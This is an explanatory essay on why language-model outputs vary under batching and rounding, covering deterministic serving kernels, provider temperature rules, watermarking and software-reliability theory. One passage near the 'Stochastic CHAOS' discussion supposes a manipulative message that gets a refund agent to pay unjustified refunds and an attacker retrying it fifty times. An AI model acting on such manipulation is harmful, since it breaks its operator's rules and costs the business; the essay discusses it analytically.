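Rounding errors in the scores are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only if two tokens are almost tied for first place. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which numbers between 8 and 16 have to be multiples of 0.0625. Suppose that "Queens" has a score of 14.0625 and "New" has 14.0000, a lead of a single step. In a batch of a different size, rounding raises the score of "New" by two steps to 14.125. "New" now has the top score, and greedy decoding picks it. If "New" had started at 11, the same shift would have left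 it almost three points behind. (These scores are invented.)

If rounding changes each score by at most ε, two tokens can swap ranks only if their scores are within 2ε of each other.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same token sequences alone and in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and all 62 changes were among the 1,405 positions where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the sequences alone a second time, nothing changed. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found such changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions in five models of up to 14 billion parameters. In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the changes involved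 a token from outside the top 50, so near ties may not explain all the changes.

These rates are low, but a single flip can change the rest of the answer. Chu and colleagues' rate of 0.48% for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems is about one flip in 200 tokens. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on the same model, first one at a time and then under ordinary traffic. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely had the same token at the same position. Some flips change only the wording, while others change whether a grader labels the answer safe.

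The frequency of "New" in these texts, 8 in 1,000, is a poor estimate of the probability the model gave it, which was probably much higher than 0.8%. "Queens" came up 124 times as often as "New". For the softmax at T = 1 to produce that ratio, the scores would have to be about 4.8 apart, and rounding errors are normally far too small to close such a gap. A gap of 0.25 is more plausible for a flip. With that gap, "Queens" would be only about 1.3 times as likely as "New", and sampling at T = 1 would produce both regularly.

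The figure of 8 in 1,000 therefore reflects how often the server's load during the experiment produced batches in which the order of addition put "New" ahead. If the server had processed every request alone, the count would have been either 0 or 1,000. If a tester counted "New York City" as a failure, the reported failure rate of 0.8% would mostly measure the server's load.

A test that uses only one sequence length can also make greedy decoding look deterministic when it isn't. With the Qwen model in bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that putting 384-token sequences in batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the leading scores at about 54% of positions. With 512-token sequences, batching changed nothing at any size they tried, apparently because the kernel library happened to add numbers in the same order each time.

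The number format also affects how often flips occur. Over 32,640 positions, the same paper reports 320 flips in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in the 32-bit format. The 32-bit format needs roughly twice the memory and computation, an overhead comparable to that of batch-invariant kernels. The paper also found that an Apple chip gave identical results for the same operation at every batch size, so floating-point arithmetic doesn't make the problem inevitable.

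### What rounding does to sampled failure rates

The same rounding errors also affect sampled runs, because they shift the probabilities the decoder samples from. Fu and colleagues measured these shifts by running each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The large variations occurred in mid-range probabilities, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed.

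The pattern follows from the softmax formula. At T = 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.02 when $p$ is 2%. In the refund example, adding 0.1 to the score of `lookup_order` would raise its probability from 63.7% to 66.0%, while adding 0.1 to the score of `deny_request` would raise the rate of wrongful denials from 1.9% to 2.1%.

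That error is small compared with the effect of raising the temperature from 1 to 2, which increases the same rate from 1.9% to 7.9%. Inference nondeterminism therefore usually matters little when sampling to estimate the rate of a rare failure. It matters much more for anyone relying on a single greedy run, because it can change the entire answer.

Findings differ on whether bigger batches make the errors worse. Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew with batch size for all the models they tested, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. The two teams tested different models and measured different quantities, so both results could be right.

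### What deterministic kernels cost

Thinking Machines Lab timed its kernels by generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code, so further work could probably reduce the slowdown.

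The SGLang team has since reduced the slowdown by combining the kernels with CUDA graphs, which let a GPU replay a recorded series of operations with a single command. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on reproducible AI systems, reports a remaining overhead of about 34%. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode.

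Deterministic decoding also slows down requests that don't need it, because every request in a batch goes through the same kernels. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handled 11 requests at a total of 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

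Gond and colleagues avoid this with a system called LLM-42, which generates tokens in the ordinary way and checks them afterwards. For a request that needs determinism, the server periodically recomputes the last few dozen tokens using a fixed input size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the recomputed tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, inserts the recomputed token there, discards the rest and continues generating. It also replaces the corresponding entries in the KV cache so that small errors can't affect later tokens.

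Checking is fast because a GPU can process many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones in sequence. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 kept total throughput at 911 tokens per second. Even when every request required determinism, the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens because of mismatches, and LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload.

MarginGate, a system by Chu and colleagues, checks only near ties, the positions where the gap between the two leading scores is below a threshold. Checking 18.6% of positions for Llama 3.1 8B, and 15.1% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was enough to make every tested answer repeat exactly. This added about half as much delay as checking every token. The saving was smaller for the reasoning model, where 49.5% of positions had to be checked. Chu and colleagues set each threshold by trial, as the smallest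 value that worked on a set of test problems, so it could miss a flip on a different kind of request.

Zhao and colleagues instead make every batch the same size. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. The server can then keep most of its fast standard kernels, because a kernel nearly always adds in the same order when its input size is fixed. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, it suits busy servers, because with only one active request, the dummy tokens made it slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch size exceeded 64.

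CoRun also makes sampling repeatable by giving each request its own seeded sequence of random numbers, which doesn't depend on the request's place in the batch. In a test at temperature 0.6, with 32 prompts on each of three large models, every prompt produced the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities alone and in a batch of 32. The outputs were at most eight tokens long, so matching text alone would be weak evidence, but identical probabilities are much less likely to occur by chance.

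Setting the temperature to zero is not necessary for repeatable output, and it is not sufficient either, because an ordinary server can give different answers to the same prompt even at T = 0.

### Training models to have wider margins

All of these methods change how the server runs the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model itself, by training it to produce fewer near ties. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

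$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max(0,\; m - (z_1 - z_2))$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, which is smaller when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The two leading scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, $m$ is the desired gap between them, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $m = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the values in the main experiment, a gap of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1, and any gap above 1.5 adds none. $m$ is set to twice the size of a rounding effect that only one position in 1,000 exceeds.

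They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. When the model processed 256 test questions in batches of 32 instead of one at a time, 53.8% of its answers changed without the penalty and 38.1% changed with it. The number of flips fell from 197 to 128. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the full set of 1,319 questions from 35.9% to 33.1%. With a smaller margin, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance, but 177 flips remained.

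Training made flips rarer but didn't make the remaining ones harder to trigger. The typical gap at a flip was 0.125 both with and without the penalty, because the rounding errors come from the hardware and software, which training doesn't change. The benefit also disappeared when the model was tested on programming problems. The trained models had only about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy.

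Even so, the experiment shows that the weights partly determine how often the batch changes a greedy answer. So two models on the same server, with the same settings and traffic, can differ in how repeatable their answers are.

### Which serving systems offer a deterministic mode

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode, so server operators can choose whether to accept its overhead. In vLLM, the operator has to turn it on. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the mode works on many NVIDIA GPUs and on some AMD and Intel chips. An earlier version of vLLM limited it to two of NVIDIA's newer product lines. vLLM also supports it on some Huawei Ascend chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the software it uses to train DeepSeek-V4.

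These deterministic modes don't always produce the same scores for the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the complete sets of scores from each system as they varied the batch, cut prompts into pieces of different sizes, reused cached results, and switched between generating tokens one at a time and processing the same tokens together. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's passed all of them with one kernel, but with the other, the scores matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating tokens one at a time and processing them together.

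The results were worse on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, where all four combinations of deterministic mode and attention kernel produced mismatches in every kind of test. One cause was a kernel that chose its method according to the longest text in the batch, so one long request could change the arithmetic for all the others. A mismatch in the last digits of the scores rarely changes the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues don't consider these mismatches necessarily bugs. But operators can't assume that a deterministic mode works for every model.

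Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also give a computer-checked proof that its scores don't depend on the batch or the cache, although the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. The proof covers only repeatability, not correctness, and Qin and colleagues note that an engine that gave every token a score of zero would also count as deterministic. Vosti generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but is slower than SGLang's.

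## In what sense the randomness is chosen, and by whom

According to premise 3, anyone who runs the model can change or remove the decoder's random draw without changing the weights. People who accept this often call the randomness a "design choice". They may mean only that the same weights could run with another setting. They may also mean that somebody has the power to change the setting, or that changing it would have little downside.

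A possible change to how a model is run matters to risk if somebody can make it and has reason to. The same weights can run at another temperature, since the softmax formula accepts any positive T, and they can also run with another prompt or other tools. That these changes are possible doesn't show how dangerous the model is, just as a mechanic's ability to replace a car's brakes doesn't show how dangerous the car is.

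### Who controls the draw

Three parties are usually involved. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it (here, the company with the refund agent), and the user sends the messages.

If the developer publishes the weights, as Alibaba does with many Qwen models, the deployer can run them on its own server and choose the temperature, the seed and the kernels. If the developer keeps the weights private, the developer or a cloud company runs the server, and the deployer can choose only the settings that the API accepts. A customer asking for a refund normally controls only the message.

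Variation from a server's traffic is also a design choice in a sense, because the operator could remove much of it by accepting slower kernels. Only the operator can make that choice, and Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed is usually no substitute. But the deployer controls much of what surrounds the model, such as the documents the agent retrieves, the rules for retrying a failed step and the checks on its actions.

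### What providers allow in late 2026

OpenAI no longer lets developers set the temperature on its strongest models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide as of November 2026, requires developers to leave temperature and top-p out of requests whenever a model reasons before answering. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can never set a temperature for these models. The same rule prevents them from requesting token probabilities, so testers have to estimate these models' failure rates by counting failures in sampled answers.

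Anthropic's API also rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming site Real Python. Anthropic confirms this for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, where a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k produces an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that non-default values can also produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts non-default values, since the November notes describe what happens when a request changes these settings.

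| Model | Can the deployer set a temperature? | Who could switch to greedy decoding? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI; the deployer with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Only the default | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Anthropic or the deployer |
| Open-weight models on the deployer's server | Yes | The deployer |

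With a fixed seed, a deployer could keep sampling and still repeat a run, but most providers promise little repeatability. In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" output through its Chat Completions interface if a developer fixes the seed and every other setting. Each response includes a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which may change a few times a year, and OpenAI says responses can differ even when the seeds and fingerprints match. This offer may be ending, since a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated.

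Microsoft, which offers a seed on its own cloud service, also promises only its best effort and warns that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes the seed for Google's models in similar terms. Cohere makes a stronger promise that the same seed gives the same tokens, although an update to the model may break this. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, lists no seed among the request settings for Claude. The company's *Glossary* warns that results at temperature zero are not fully deterministic, whether customers use its own service or a cloud partner's.

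A deployer can also believe it has set the temperature to zero when it hasn't. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7. The agent-building library Agno used to treat an explicit 0 as a missing value for Claude, which left the temperature at a default near 1.0. If this had happened to someone testing the refund request, the chance of seeing no wrongful denial in 20 runs at T = 1 would have been about 68%. A tester who counted only denials could easily have seen none and attributed that to greedy decoding.

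Premise 3 therefore needs narrower wording. OpenAI can change the draw for GPT-6 Astra, but a company that builds a support agent on Astra can't, and neither can its customers. The company can't change the temperature any more than it can change the weights. A failure rate measured through the same API already reflects the temperature the company's product will use, as long as OpenAI doesn't change the default. The company still has to account for other settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, offers five levels of reasoning effort, and a rate measured at one level may not hold at another.

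### A draw that depends on a secret key

Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers to mark AI-generated content, which gives Anthropic another reason to control the random draw. Anthropic marks text by hiding a statistical pattern, a watermark, in it. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a random number normally settles the choice between words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words supply the randomness instead. Anyone with the key can check whether a text fits the choices the key would have produced.

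Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as they would be with dice, but someone who knows the starting digit can predict every move. The developer now controls both the temperature and the source of the randomness, and the user doesn't see either of them.

This kind of watermark works only when the decoder can choose between tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token, so Anthropic couldn't switch to it without finding another way to mark text. Even changing the temperature, top-p or top-k in a request may make the watermark unreliable on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark probably isn't why Anthropic removed the temperature setting, because Claude Opus 4.7 lost the setting before it had a watermark.

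### The price of always taking the top token

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding from models of the GPT-2 generation often produced repetitive, degenerate text, and they proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Each time a phrase was repeated, the model gave another repetition a higher probability, so a greedy decoder that entered a loop tended to stay in it. Sampling can escape the loop because it eventually picks a different token.

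Penalizing repeated tokens is another remedy that needs no random draw. In OpenAI's version, the software lowers a token's score by a fixed amount once the token has appeared, and by a further amount for each appearance. If both amounts are 0.5, a token that has appeared three times loses 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 points. OpenAI warns that strong penalties can noticeably reduce quality. Penalties also make the decoder depart from the scores the model computed, which is a problem for anyone who regards greedy output as the model's true behaviour.

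Repetition became a problem again with reasoning models, whose long chains of steps leave more room for loops. DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that greedy decoding caused more repetition and made test results vary considerably between successive versions of the model. The company therefore tested R1 at a temperature of 0.6, with several samples per question. In its 2025 instructions for Qwen3, Alibaba tells users not to use greedy decoding in reasoning mode, because it can lead to worse answers and endless repetition. Newer models may work better with greedy decoding, but outsiders can't check this for GPT-6 Astra because they can't run it that way.

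Greedy decoding also rules out methods that compare several attempts at one problem, because the attempts would normally all give the same answer. One such method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 32%.

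Developers need varied attempts most of all in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts, six earning a reward of 1 and two earning 0. The average is 0.75, so each good attempt scores 0.25 above it and each bad one 0.75 below. Training then makes the good attempts more likely and the bad ones less likely. Eight identical greedy attempts would all earn the average reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

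That last drawback affects the developer during training. A deployer could still run the finished model greedily, and some products would lose little. A support agent that chooses among four actions, for example, has little use for variety. For a writing assistant or a reasoning model with long answers, greedy decoding can make the product so much worse that hardly any deployer would choose it. Premise 3 is still true in those cases, but it is much less convincing to suggest that somebody could simply switch the failures off.

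### The argument over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats different outputs from identical requests as a bug to fix. *Stochastic CHAOS*, subtitled "Why Deterministic Inference Kills", takes the opposite view. It argues that a language model represents a probability distribution over possible answers, and that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides information that an evaluator needs.

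The paper argues that testing with one greedy answer underestimates what a model can do, because the right answer may have a substantial probability without being the one greedy decoding picks. It also underestimates how fragile the model is, since a model that looks reliable on a standard prompt may fail when someone rewords the prompt. Some abilities that appear quite suddenly as models get larger show up in sampled success rates but not in greedy ones. Methods such as self-consistency lose their benefit under greedy decoding. The paper also reports safety tests in which greedy runs missed harmful answers that repeated sampling found.

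These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer per prompt, but much weaker reasons to reject deterministic inference, because they concern greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* conflates the two by defining bitwise determinism, its strictest standard, in a way that excludes sampling. But sampled runs can also be repeatable, as CoRun showed, and a tester who wants a hundred different answers can use a hundred seeds, which Thinking Machines Lab's kernels allow.

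Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, and the usual calculations assume that those attempts are sampled from the probabilities the training program computes. If the sampling software rounds differently from the training software, the attempts come from slightly different probabilities. Deterministic kernels can remove that mismatch while the decoder continues to sample.

*Stochastic CHAOS* concedes that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and some scientific audits. It also cites studies in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero, purely because of the serving system. Anyone comparing two models by such scores would surely want to remove that source of error.

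The paper also argues that determinism makes an exploit work every time once an attacker has found it. But sampling gives only limited protection. If a manipulative message gets the support agent to pay an unjustified refund in 2% of sampled runs, an attacker who can send it 50 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success. An exploit that works every time is also easier for the defender to reproduce, and therefore to fix.

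The paper's alternative to bitwise determinism is its most useful part for understanding failure rates. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same from one set of runs to the next, even if individual answers differ. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the decision stays the same, whatever the wording. A company that has accepted one wrongful denial in 100 requests needs a stable denial rate but doesn't need identical texts. If the refund agent denies 15 of 1,000 requests on Monday and 24 on Tuesday, chance alone could easily explain the difference at a constant rate of 1.9%. A rise to 79 would mean that something had changed, perhaps the temperature.

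### A chosen draw with a proven failure probability

Suppose a deployer controls the temperature and could set it to zero without any drawback. The failure rate under sampling could still be a real probability, even though the random step is optional. The Miller–Rabin primality test supports this, since it is a computer program that draws random numbers only because its designers decided it should.

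The test checks whether a large odd number $n$ is prime, which matters in cryptography. The program writes $n - 1$ as $2^s d$, where $d$ is odd. In each round, it picks a random whole number $a$ from 2 to $n - 2$, called the base, and finds the remainder when $a^d$ is divided by $n$. If the remainder is 1 or $n - 1$, $n$ passes the round. Otherwise, the program squares the remainder up to $s - 1$ times, each time dividing by $n$ and keeping the remainder. If one of these remainders is $n - 1$, $n$ passes the round, and if none is, $n$ is certainly composite (not prime).

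For $n = 25$, $n - 1$ is 24, or $2^3 \times 3$, so $d = 3$. With the base 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21. The value 24 never appears, so the program correctly reports that 25 is composite. With the base 7, the remainders are 18 and then 24, so 25 wrongly passes. Only two of the 22 possible bases, 7 and 18, cause this error, so each round has a one in 11 chance of being wrong.

A prime number always passes. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for every odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases let it pass. If the program draws the bases independently, a composite number survives $k$ rounds with probability at most

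$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^k = 4^{-k}$$

For ten rounds, that is about one in a million. Programmers rely on this figure even though they chose to use random bases. The bases usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so they are no more random than a language model's samples.

Removing the random draw doesn't reveal a truer failure rate either. A programmer could test every number with the same list of bases. The first twelve primes are known to give no errors for numbers below $2^{64}$, but a fixed list can fail badly for larger numbers. In 1995, François Arnault published a 397-digit composite number that passes the test for every prime base below 307. A program that used only those bases would get this number wrong on every run, while a program with random bases would get it wrong at most a quarter of the time in each round. Greedy decoding likewise removes some failures and makes others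 certain.

So the fact that someone chose the randomness doesn't make the probability unreal. Miller–Rabin does, however, have a proof that covers every input, which a language model lacks. The limit of $4^{-k}$ holds for any composite number, even one an attacker picked, provided the attacker can't predict the bases. No comparable theorem limits how often a support agent wrongly denies a refund. Its rate could be 1.9% for "refund order please" and 60% for a differently worded request, and sampling the first request a million times would not reveal the 60% rate.

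Repetition also helps less with a language model than with the Miller–Rabin primality test. Each extra round of Miller–Rabin cuts the limit on the error probability to a quarter, and a single failed round proves that the number is composite. An extra sample from a language model gives no such guarantee, and a majority vote can make a wrong answer more likely. A tester can still estimate the agent's failure probability by sampling, but the estimate applies only to the request profile tested.

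## How deterministic software can have a failure probability

A support agent that uses greedy decoding gives the same refund request the same answer every time, provided the server's arithmetic is reproducible. The strongest version of the temperature-zero argument is that this agent has no failure probability because no deterministic process can have one. Safety engineers debated that assumption decades before anyone deployed a language model, because they had to decide whether the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor could have a failure rate.

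### Random and systematic failures

Engineers call a failure random if it comes from physical wear or chance damage, as when a relay burns out. They call it systematic if it comes from a design fault, so that it recurs whenever its exact conditions recur. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, which seems to mean they can't have a probability.

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that deterministic software can have a failure probability. Software failures are "systematic" in that a program that fails on an input once will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. But users and regulators want to know how often the program will fail in service, which depends on when a triggering input next arrives. Nobody knows this in advance, so the timing of failures is uncertain even though the result of each input is fixed.

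Suppose the greedy support agent wrongly denies every request that mentions both a gift card and a cancelled order, and no others. If one request in 500 mentions both, the company should expect about two wrongful denials in every 1,000 requests. It can't predict which customer will be wrongly denied next, even though nothing in the agent is random.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes an assessor's uncertainty about which inputs make deterministic software fail from uncertainty about which inputs will arrive. A tester who discovers the rule about gift cards removes only the first uncertainty.

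Littlewood adds that some software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing. A modern example is the way other people's requests affect the arithmetic inside a language model.

Safety standards disagree about whether to put numbers on software failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily. It defines the software's part of safety integrity in terms of systematic failures, so it allows a systematic failure to have a probability. At level 2 of the standard's four safety integrity levels, a safety function that acts only when needed must have a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 on each occasion.

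*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out an oddity, however: IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software itself is this reliable. It recommends development methods instead. The aviation standard DO-178C goes further and doesn't derive failure rates from its software levels. The stated reason is that the available prediction methods didn't give trustworthy results. This objection is about measurement and leaves open whether software has a failure rate.

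### Drawing requests from an urn

In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, uses a model from probability theory to explain how deterministic software can have a failure probability. An urn is full of white and black balls. Someone draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs the urn. Each draw has the same chance of producing a black ball, whatever came before. The draws form a Bernoulli process, and over many draws the share of black balls drawn approaches the share in the urn.

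Each ball in Ladkin's urn stands for one past run of a program. Ladkin writes the program's input on the ball and colours it white if the output was correct and black if it wasn't. Because the program is deterministic, balls with the same input always have the same colour, and the only chance event is which ball is drawn. Common inputs appear on more balls than rare ones, so the urn also reflects the request profile.

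In symbols, the failure probability is

$$p = \sum_x w(x)\,F(x)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the share of requests that are $x$, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Reliability engineers call $p$ the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one occasion when the system has to act. For the greedy agent, $F(x)$ is 1 for requests that make up 0.2% of the total, so $p$ is 0.2%. Every $F(x)$ is 0 or 1 because the program is deterministic, but $p$ can fall between 0 and 1 because it is their weighted average.

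The model works only under strict conditions, one of which is that the request profile must be the same in future use as in the records. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a "similar" profile isn't good enough. For example, a particular combination of inputs can put some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. Records of normal operation won't contain that combination. If it occasionally turns up in a new customer's data, the software will occasionally fail, even if every other input matches the records exactly.

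The draws must also be independent, so nothing may carry over from one demand to the next. But much software retains data from earlier inputs. For instance, a function that reacts to a rapid rise in temperature needs the earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with this by treating everything between two resets as a single input. By the same reasoning, one demand on the support agent would be a whole conversation, since the model starts each conversation with a fresh context. This wouldn't work for an agent that keeps notes about customers between conversations.

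It also works badly for software that runs for a long time. For an operating system, a single demand would be everything between start-up and shut-down. That sequence will almost certainly never occur again, so even a hundred million hours of failure-free records don't support a simple calculation. An AI agent that works on the same code for days raises a similar difficulty.

Finally, the tester must notice every failure. Ladkin imagines a blind observer who guesses the colour of each ball drawn from an urn. Even if every ball were white, the observer would report about half of the draws as failures. Testers can also overlook conditions that affect the software. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured the assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working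 properly.

### Deterministic is not the same as predictable

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) argue in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that statistics can apply to deterministic software. A program is deterministic if its starting state and inputs fix everything it does. It is predictable only if someone can work out the result beforehand with the time and computing power available. Statistics applies to whatever people can't predict, whether or not it is deterministic.

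A deterministic process can be hard to predict. The seed of a pseudo-random number generator fixes every number it produces, but designers make those numbers impractical to predict. Chaotic formulas are another example. Suppose we start with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with $4x(1 - x)$. A small difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step on average, so a difference of one millionth grows until the two sequences are unrelated after about 20 steps. A computer has to round most of the numbers, so its result after thousands of steps doesn't show what the exact answer would be.

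A fact can also be uncertain because nobody has looked. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of guessing how many orange sweets are in a jar. The number is already fixed, but a player can sensibly ask how likely a guess is to be within five of it. For the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that probability reflects the odds at which the player would bet. A tester who hasn't yet tried a request on the greedy agent is in the same position as the player.

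Their best example is a die. If a robot hand throws a die in a closed room, the die's position, speed and spin at release, along with the air currents, determine which face will land on top. An onlooker with a good camera and a fast enough computer could know the result before the die lands, but one who knows only broad ranges for the speed and spin could not. For the second onlooker, the probability of a six is the share of possible throws that end in a six, which is about one in six for a fair die.

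They don't think this probability is a physical property of the die, any more than a road accident is a property of the cars. This agrees with part of the temperature-zero argument, since the greedy agent's 0.2% depends on how many customers mention gift cards and cancelled orders as well as on its weights. But that doesn't make the 0.2% meaningless, or mean that the company can ignore it.

### Counters, leap days and combat

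The most detailed objections are in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Daniels and Tudor, engineers who work on safety-critical software, accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they reject the assumption that the chance of success is the same on every run.

Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter can't go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A tester who had watched all the successful runs would be very confident in the program just before it failed. In another example, a program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without a fault for 35,040 hours and then fails on the last day of February 2020.

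Daniels and Tudor also object to treating a million copies that each run for an hour as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million hours, because the short runs can't show whether a program will last two hours. Defects also tend to cluster. In one mathematical library, about 80% of the components had no known defect. A failure in one component should therefore make a tester more suspicious of that component's other functions, which a model with a single constant failure rate doesn't account for.

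These are strong objections to careless testing, but they don't show that a deterministic program has no failure probability. The counter's value and the date both affect the result, so both belong in the description of the input. When they are included, the first program fails on one run in 65,536 and the second on one day in 1,461. The testers went wrong because their records left them out, though it is much harder to list every relevant condition beforehand than to notice afterwards which ones were missing.

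Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit simple safety logic that stores nothing between runs. A single call to a language model is unusually close to that case, because anything it can use from earlier in the conversation has to be in its context. The difficulty is the request profile, because a refund request can take an enormous number of forms and next month's customers may not write like last month's.

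Instead of statistics, Daniels and Tudor recommend proving mathematically that software meets its specification, and writing the specification more carefully. They report that no passenger jet has been lost because software developed to the older standard DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Leveson would agree that requirements are important. But nobody has a complete formal specification of a correct reply to a customer, so proof can't yet replace testing for a support agent.

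Jensen (2015) argued in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, that probability may be the wrong tool for some kinds of uncertainty. He was replying to Littlewood, who had reused a passage he first wrote about thirty years earlier and had called probability the only candidate for calculating with uncertainty. Jensen, who had spent decades on military systems, wrote that failures in combat are too irregular and too dependent on one another for probability to describe. In his view, treating them as a random process discards important information and can get people killed. He recommended other formal methods for reasoning under uncertainty.

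Jensen objects that an enemy looks for the inputs that make a system fail, so past failure frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. A customer who tries to trick the support agent does the same. This objection doesn't depend on determinism, and it would apply equally to a program that made random choices.

Littlewood's argument about software doesn't depend on his claim about probability, which is too strong if other methods can also handle uncertainty numerically. In the same message, he said that not every system fits his and Ladkin's model and that engineers must check its conditions before using it. Those conditions are at least plausible for ordinary customers, whose requests don't depend on finding the agent's weaknesses.

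### The seed as one more input

The urn model also covers an agent that samples, if its seed counts as part of the input. With everything else held fixed:

$$\text{output} = f(\text{request}, \text{seed})$$

Hydari and Iqbal used a script to run two matching copies of GPT-2, and they explain why such copies must produce the same text. Both copies compute the same probabilities for the first token and draw the same random number, so they pick the same token. Their contexts and random number generators still match afterwards, so the same is true of every later token.

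This argument holds at any temperature. An agent that samples at T = 1 with a known seed is as deterministic as a greedy one. It fails whenever the exact conditions that trigger the failure recur, which is how Littlewood describes systematic failure, except that these conditions now include the seed.

The failure probability becomes the share of request-seed pairs that fail, weighted by how often each pair occurs in use:

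$$p = \sum_x \sum_s w(x)\,v(s)\,F(x, s)$$

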